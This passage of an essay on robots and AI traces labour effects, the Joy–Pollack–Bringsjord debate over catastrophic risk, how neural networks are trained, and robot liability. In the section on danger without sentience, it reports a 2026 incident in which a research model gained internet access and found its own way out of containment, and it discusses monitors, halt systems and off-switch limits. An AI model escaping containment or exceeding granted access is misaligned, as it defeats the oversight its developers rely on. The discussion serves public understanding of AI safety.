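The operators are also helping to train the AI meant to replace them. Other workers provide training data without controlling a robot. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) described Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in an Indian textile factory for $90 a month. Her employer had told her three times to wear a camera that recorded her hand movements, and she learned from NPR's reporter that the recordings were for training robots. She said her job was the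 only one she knew how to do. A company that records workers to train robots could at least tell them why and pay them extra.

### Lost jobs and missing jobs

Pollack acknowledged in 2001 that robots "may even put people out of work". He said the ink-jet printer had displaced scriveners, who copied documents by hand, and the cash machine had displaced bank tellers. Both examples oversimplify. Typewriters and photocopiers had left scriveners little to do long before ink-jet printers. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines reduced the number of tellers each American branch needed, but also made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers did not fall for decades.

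Agility, which has a commercial interest in the question, makes a similar argument about humanoids. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the company said that its robots do not take jobs from people, because American warehouses have more than a million vacancies a year. It pointed out that Amazon had installed more than a million robots over 13 years while hiring another 1.4 million people. But Amazon's sales also grew greatly in those years, so the figures do not show how many people it would have hired without the robots.

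So far the clearest signs of trouble are in offices, where few robots work. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) described how the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to employers hiring fewer people, not layoffs.

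AI may be one cause, but the timing alone does not prove it. Interest rates rose in the same period, and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. Data on entry-level jobs provide somewhat stronger evidence, because they separate industries by their use of AI. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the whole economy hardly changed. But industries that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

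The latest figures, however, show job openings rising in two fields that seem especially exposed to AI. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that openings in October 2026 rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Layoffs stayed near historic lows. But employers can advertise a job without filling it, and the overall rate of hiring did not change.

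## Autonomy, catastrophe and responsibility

When Pollack gave his interview in 2001, some people feared much worse from robots than lost jobs. A year earlier Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had warned in a *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened human survival. Pollack agreed with some of this. The logician Selmer Bringsjord later rejected Joy's claims about robots.

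### What Joy, Pollack and Bringsjord feared

Joy (2000) developed *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* from a short talk he gave in October 1999. In the essay, he compared the new technologies with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes large-scale uranium processing and knowledge that few people have, but Joy expected the dangerous technologies of the 21st century to be small and portable, so that a handful of individuals could use them. He also thought people might well create artificial intelligences superior to their own within the century.

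According to CreativePro's *Notes from the Epicenter*, Joy saw self-replication as the main problem. Machines that copy themselves can multiply exponentially. If one machine builds a copy of itself in a day, and every copy does the same, there will be 2³⁰ machines after 30 days, or just over a billion, while a factory that makes one machine a day will have made 30.

Superior intelligence is a separate danger from self-replication. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reported that Joy asked an audience in 2000, "Do we want to make a robotic intelligence that exceeds us?" Bacteria multiply without being intelligent, and a very intelligent machine could be dangerous even if only one existed.

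Pollack accepted in 2001 that there were risks, especially from artificial chemistries, genetically engineered species and tiny weapons. But he ranked pollution, disease and war higher, and thought poverty and desperation could trigger catastrophes. He called runaway replication "impractical" at the scale of motors and metal. No robot would be able to "eat an old fax machine to make babies", and none would control the factories and natural resources it needed to make more of itself.

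The fax machine is a joke, but the argument behind it is sound, because a robot needs working motors and chips and can't easily get them from scrap. His point about factories is weaker, because an owner might let software control a factory to save money. Joy was at least as worried about engineered viruses and other things much smaller than a robot, and neither point applies to them.

Pollack thought there was a "very slight risk" that servers and routers on a network might become self-aware through the sheer amount of computing they did together. He reasoned that because nobody understands how billions of neurons become a coherent personality, nobody can say whether a million servers could organise themselves. This argument from ignorance can't show that self-awareness is likely, and Pollack didn't use it that way. He had once proposed that the Pentagon watch communications and power networks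 for signs of artificial life, much as astronomers listen for signals from other civilisations. In the near term, he was far more worried about email viruses that could cripple critical infrastructure. He also said that the greatest threat to the human condition was the end of property, when people could no longer own their books, records and software.

Bringsjord answered Joy at a symposium in 2005 and in a journal article in 2008. He argued that Joy's reasoning gave no grounds to expect a dark future from AI and robotics, and that people should fear what some human beings may do with robots. He doubted that machines would ever match the human mind. In a side argument, he pointed out that researchers had been trying since 1950. If the mind were a kind of computation, he thought, 50 years should have been enough, yet no machine could converse as well as a sharp toddler. AI models now converse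 far better than toddlers, so that evidence no longer holds. Bringsjord had said that his case against Joy didn't depend on this argument, and he also had doubts about machine consciousness that fluent conversation doesn't settle. But anyone who was relaxed about Joy's superior machines because they seemed far off has less reason to be relaxed now.

Bringsjord wanted engineers to control robots with formal logic so they could prove in advance that a robot's actions would be permissible. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected that an intelligent machine must learn its own model of the world from experience, and that this model could override ethical rules written as logic. He also complained that Bringsjord raised Joy's concerns only to rebut them, and that the symposium neglected practical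 problems such as nearly total unemployment.

Joy and Bringsjord were closer than this dispute suggests. In his lecture *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy (2006) spoke mainly about individuals and small groups who might use self-replicating technologies, biological or otherwise, to cause something like a pandemic. Like Bringsjord, he was afraid of what people would do. They disagreed about whether the machines might also become dangerous without anyone intending it.

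### Why a mind would be too long to write

Pollack thought machine minds were possible but a long way off, because no team of programmers could write one. In his 2007 essay, he estimated that software becomes unmanageable somewhere between 10 million and 100 million lines of code, even with the best engineering practices. He assumed that a sentient animal's mind would take tens of billions of lines. A mind of 20 billion lines would be 200 to 2,000 times the manageable length.

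He gave no reason for the limit, but a common explanation is that a program's parts interfere with one another. A program with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that might conflict, so going from 10 parts to 100 raises the number of possible conflicts from 45 to 4,950, a 110-fold increase. Programmers can reduce the problem by keeping parts separate, but they can't eliminate it.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, believed in a similar limit. In Sky Lemon's *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development*, he said that nobody would write programs bigger than about ten million lines without a different way of creating software. Google's shared repository had about two billion lines by 2015, but they belonged to many separate programs, so they don't refute his claim about a single program.

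The estimate for the mind is much shakier. Pollack supported it by saying that bodies are made of tens of billions of cells, but a human body has around 30 trillion. His figure is closer to the number of neurons in a human brain, about 86 billion. It is also unclear why one cell should correspond to one line of code.

A different way of counting gives a very different answer. The human genome has about three billion letters, and since each is one of four possibilities, it carries two bits:

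3 billion letters × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes.

At 40 characters a line, this is about 19 million lines, well within the range that Pollack thought companies could manage. The comparison is unfair to him in one respect, because a genome does nothing outside a living cell, and a brain also learns from its surroundings as it grows, so a grown animal's mind contains much that its genome doesn't. But it still shows that a fairly short description can produce something very complicated if the right process carries it out.

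Pollack was interested in that kind of process. He wanted researchers to stop simulating human mental faculties, and even to stop trying to understand the brain, and instead to study how nature designs minds and brains. The year before, he had made a related argument in *Mindless Intelligence*, that AI had stalled because it was preoccupied with simulating the human mind, and that researchers could revive it by studying intelligence in natural systems outside the mind. The article's keywords include evolution, self-organisation and embryogenesis (the growth of an embryo). Evolution is a good example of intelligence without a mind, since it produced eyes and wings without anyone planning them.

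By 2007 Pollack's laboratory had evolved some designs that beat human ones, including sorting networks, which put numbers in order through a fixed series of comparisons. These designs are impressive but narrow. Pollack did not say when sentience would arrive, but he expected it to come from an open-ended version of the process that keeps producing new kinds of complexity instead of stopping at a good solution.

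### Networks that nobody wrote or bred

The AI models of 2026 got past Pollack's limit in a different way. Programmers write a fairly short program that defines a neural network and trains it on data. The training sets the strengths of the network's connections, which determine most of what the model can do. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion of these strengths. No team could have chosen that many by hand, though a connection strength isn't equivalent to a line of code.

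Nor did anyone breed them through random changes and selection, as Pollack and Lipson bred their crawlers. The usual way of training a network calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the network's error. It then adjusts all of them at once:

new strength = old strength − step size × (change in error ÷ change in strength).

The formula weakens a connection if strengthening it would increase the error, and strengthens it if that would reduce the error. Training works with billions of connections because it gives a direction for changing each one. A crawler's score measured only how well the whole robot had done, and random changes to billions of connections would nearly all be useless or harmful.

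Pollack was therefore right that people wouldn't write such systems directly and that an automatic process would have to produce their complexity, though so far he has been wrong about which process. Part of his idea remains in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This is similar to selection, but it usually acts on one network's behaviour rather than on a population of competing designs.

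As Pollack recommended, researchers made progress without first working out how people think. But language models still draw on human minds, because they learn largely from text that people wrote.

None of this shows that machines have become sentient, which was the subject of Pollack's 2007 estimate. A defender could say that today's models are capable without being sentient, and that sentience will still have to come from an evolutionary process. That may be true, but then the lines-of-code argument is much less useful for predicting danger, because a machine can do damage without feeling anything.

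Complexity that arises without a designer, whether by evolution or by training, is also harder to understand. Engineers can usually explain what each part of a program they wrote is for, but they have to test a trained one to discover what it does. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed that developers prepare structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier (most capable) model. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. But OpenAI conceded that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings "emergent complexity", the kind of complexity Pollack had spent his career trying to produce.

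### Danger without sentience or replication

In 2026 OpenAI had several incidents that look little like the scenarios of 2000. A security incident in July involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, it showed that isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models on their own. In September, a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

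A capable model and a gap in its containment were enough to cause concern. The model didn't have to copy itself, and nobody had to settle whether it was conscious before deciding to stop. The case also fits poorly with the view that the only danger comes from people. *Just Another Artifact*, an early paper on the website of the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, identified the real danger of AI as misuse, through carelessness or malevolence, by the people who control it. The gap in containment could be called careless, but that description leaves out what was new, which is that the model found its own way out, as a hammer left in an unlocked shed cannot.

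OpenAI has since removed live internet access from frontier training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the decision in October as a response to a series of incidents. The company's strongest models now continually test the containment, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI also monitors all internal use of its models with tools. These descriptions are OpenAI's own. Its account of what went wrong deserves more trust than its assurance that the new safeguards are adequate, because it had little to gain by inventing an embarrassing incident.

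Pollack's worry about email viruses is still relevant. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it was tightening its safeguards because of the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's risk framework. A model that can break into computers threatens the same infrastructure Pollack worried about in 2001.

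Pollack's argument that robots can't easily build other robots doesn't apply to computer viruses, which copy themselves in a moment. The ILOVEYOU worm had spread around the world by email less than a year before his interview. AI models are software too, and copying one takes suitable computers and access to its files, but no mines or motor factories. His argument is therefore no reason to expect AI models to stay on the computers where their developers put them.

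OpenAI is also concerned about models that help to build better models. In a 2026 policy statement, it cited its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that the rise of machine intelligence, including possible recursive self-improvement, called for "extreme caution". The company said it would support international approaches to preserving human control and deciding when development should slow or stop. Taking engineers out of AI design would save money, as Pollack had hoped it would for robots, but it would also remove people who might notice something going wrong.

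In 2005, a Slashdot reader commenting on balancedi's post anticipated part of this. The reader worried that a computer might outthink people by so much that they could no longer check its reasoning for errors, and wanted to bar machines from rapid critical thinking until people had gone through the process with them. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, but checking a machine's reasoning is still difficult. An automated monitor can process far more of a model's output than a person can, but somebody then has to check the monitor.

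Even a working off switch has limits. Joy's *Wired* essay quoted an argument by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, that people might hand over so many decisions to machines that switching them off would amount to suicide, even if the machines never seized power. Bringsjord called the argument fallacious, and it certainly doesn't prove that this will happen, because people can keep other ways of doing things. But it does show that a switch stops being useful once people can't do without the machines. OpenAI could stop work on its most capable models for eleven days because the pause mainly delayed research. It would be much harder to pause the same models if a hospital or an electricity grid ran on them.

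### Who answers for an autonomous machine

One reader of balancedi's post thought Pollack's essay was nice and simple but barely explored the subject, and listed questions that they said it had missed. When is someone responsible for a machine that they configured but that works independently? If a person and a robot work on something together, who gets the blame when it fails? These are good questions whether or not Pollack addressed them.

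Five years later a group of British experts gave a firm answer. In September 2010 two research councils, the EPSRC for engineering and the AHRC for the humanities, brought together 14 people from technology, law, the arts and social science, including Bryson. EPSRC's *Principles of robotics* sets out the five rules they wrote for people who design, sell and use robots. The second begins, "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." Under the fifth, it must be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

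The group rejected Asimov's laws for much the same reasons that the laws fail for a cash machine, and treated robots as tools and products. This suits Pollack's broad definition of a robot, which includes ink-jet printers, since nobody would sue a printer.

For the fifth rule, the group compared cars and dogs under British law. A car has a registered keeper, but dog owners did not have to register. The group preferred the car model because an injured person who wanted compensation would need a starting point for finding who was responsible. They suggested a public register or a searchable online licence for each robot, perhaps only for robots whose ownership isn't obvious, such as one that roams outside a house. A Slashdot reader had instead compared robots with animals, as property that needs legal attention only in special cases, an approach that would work for a robot that stays indoors.

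Suppose a delivery robot learns to cut across a cycle path and injures a cyclist. The register would identify its owner. The owner might have to pay if they had switched off a safety feature, and the manufacturer might have to pay if it had never tested the robot near bicycles. EPSRC says the two can also share liability and that legal rules for dividing it already exist, though the law might need to clarify them or require insurance.

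The principle is less convincing in its claim that a human will be "to blame" whenever a robot malfunctions and causes damage, because someone can be liable without being to blame. If the robot behaved in a way that no competent designer could have foreseen, and the owner used it as instructed, it may still be fair to make the manufacturer pay, because it profits from the robots and can spread the cost over all its customers. But the manufacturer did nothing wrong, and calling it guilty would only encourage manufacturers to hide what they know.

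In 2017 the European Parliament went further and approved a resolution that envisaged a special legal status, "electronic persons", for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The following year, more than 150 experts told the European Commission that the idea was inappropriate and could breach human rights law, Cuddy (2018) reported in the Euronews article *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*. They thought science fiction had distorted its supporters' picture of robots. Another objection is practical. A robot has no money unless someone gives it some, so a victim who could sue only the robot might get nothing, while the company that built it escaped liability. Supporters could answer that companies are also legal persons, and that a law could require every robot to carry a compensation fund. But compulsory insurance would achieve the same result without treating the robot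 as a person.

Like the British principle, the newer laws for frontier AI place duties on companies and none on models. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the Californian law as requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. These duties are different from liability, so a company could publish its framework and report an accident on time without settling who should compensate the people hurt. Reports do help victims indirectly, because they create evidence about what the company knew.

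Joy proposed a way to make developers pay in advance. In 2006 Joy suggested that anyone doing something with a risk of catastrophe should have to insure against it, so that the risk became part of the cost of doing business. A drug company, for example, would have to convince an actuary that its product was safe, and would no longer need a regulator's approval. If a project had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected loss would be

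$10 billion ÷ 10,000 = $1 million a year,

and the insurer would charge somewhat more than that. A developer who cut the risk in half could save about $500,000 a year.

Actuaries normally estimate such probabilities from past accidents, but there are hardly any for a new kind of AI model. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the premium should be $100 million, and nobody might discover the error until the accident happened. Insurance also does nothing about terrorists, who won't buy a policy. It could work well for ordinary robot accidents, much as it does for cars. After the catastrophes Joy feared most, there might be nobody left to pay, so a premium would help only if it made developers more careful beforehand.
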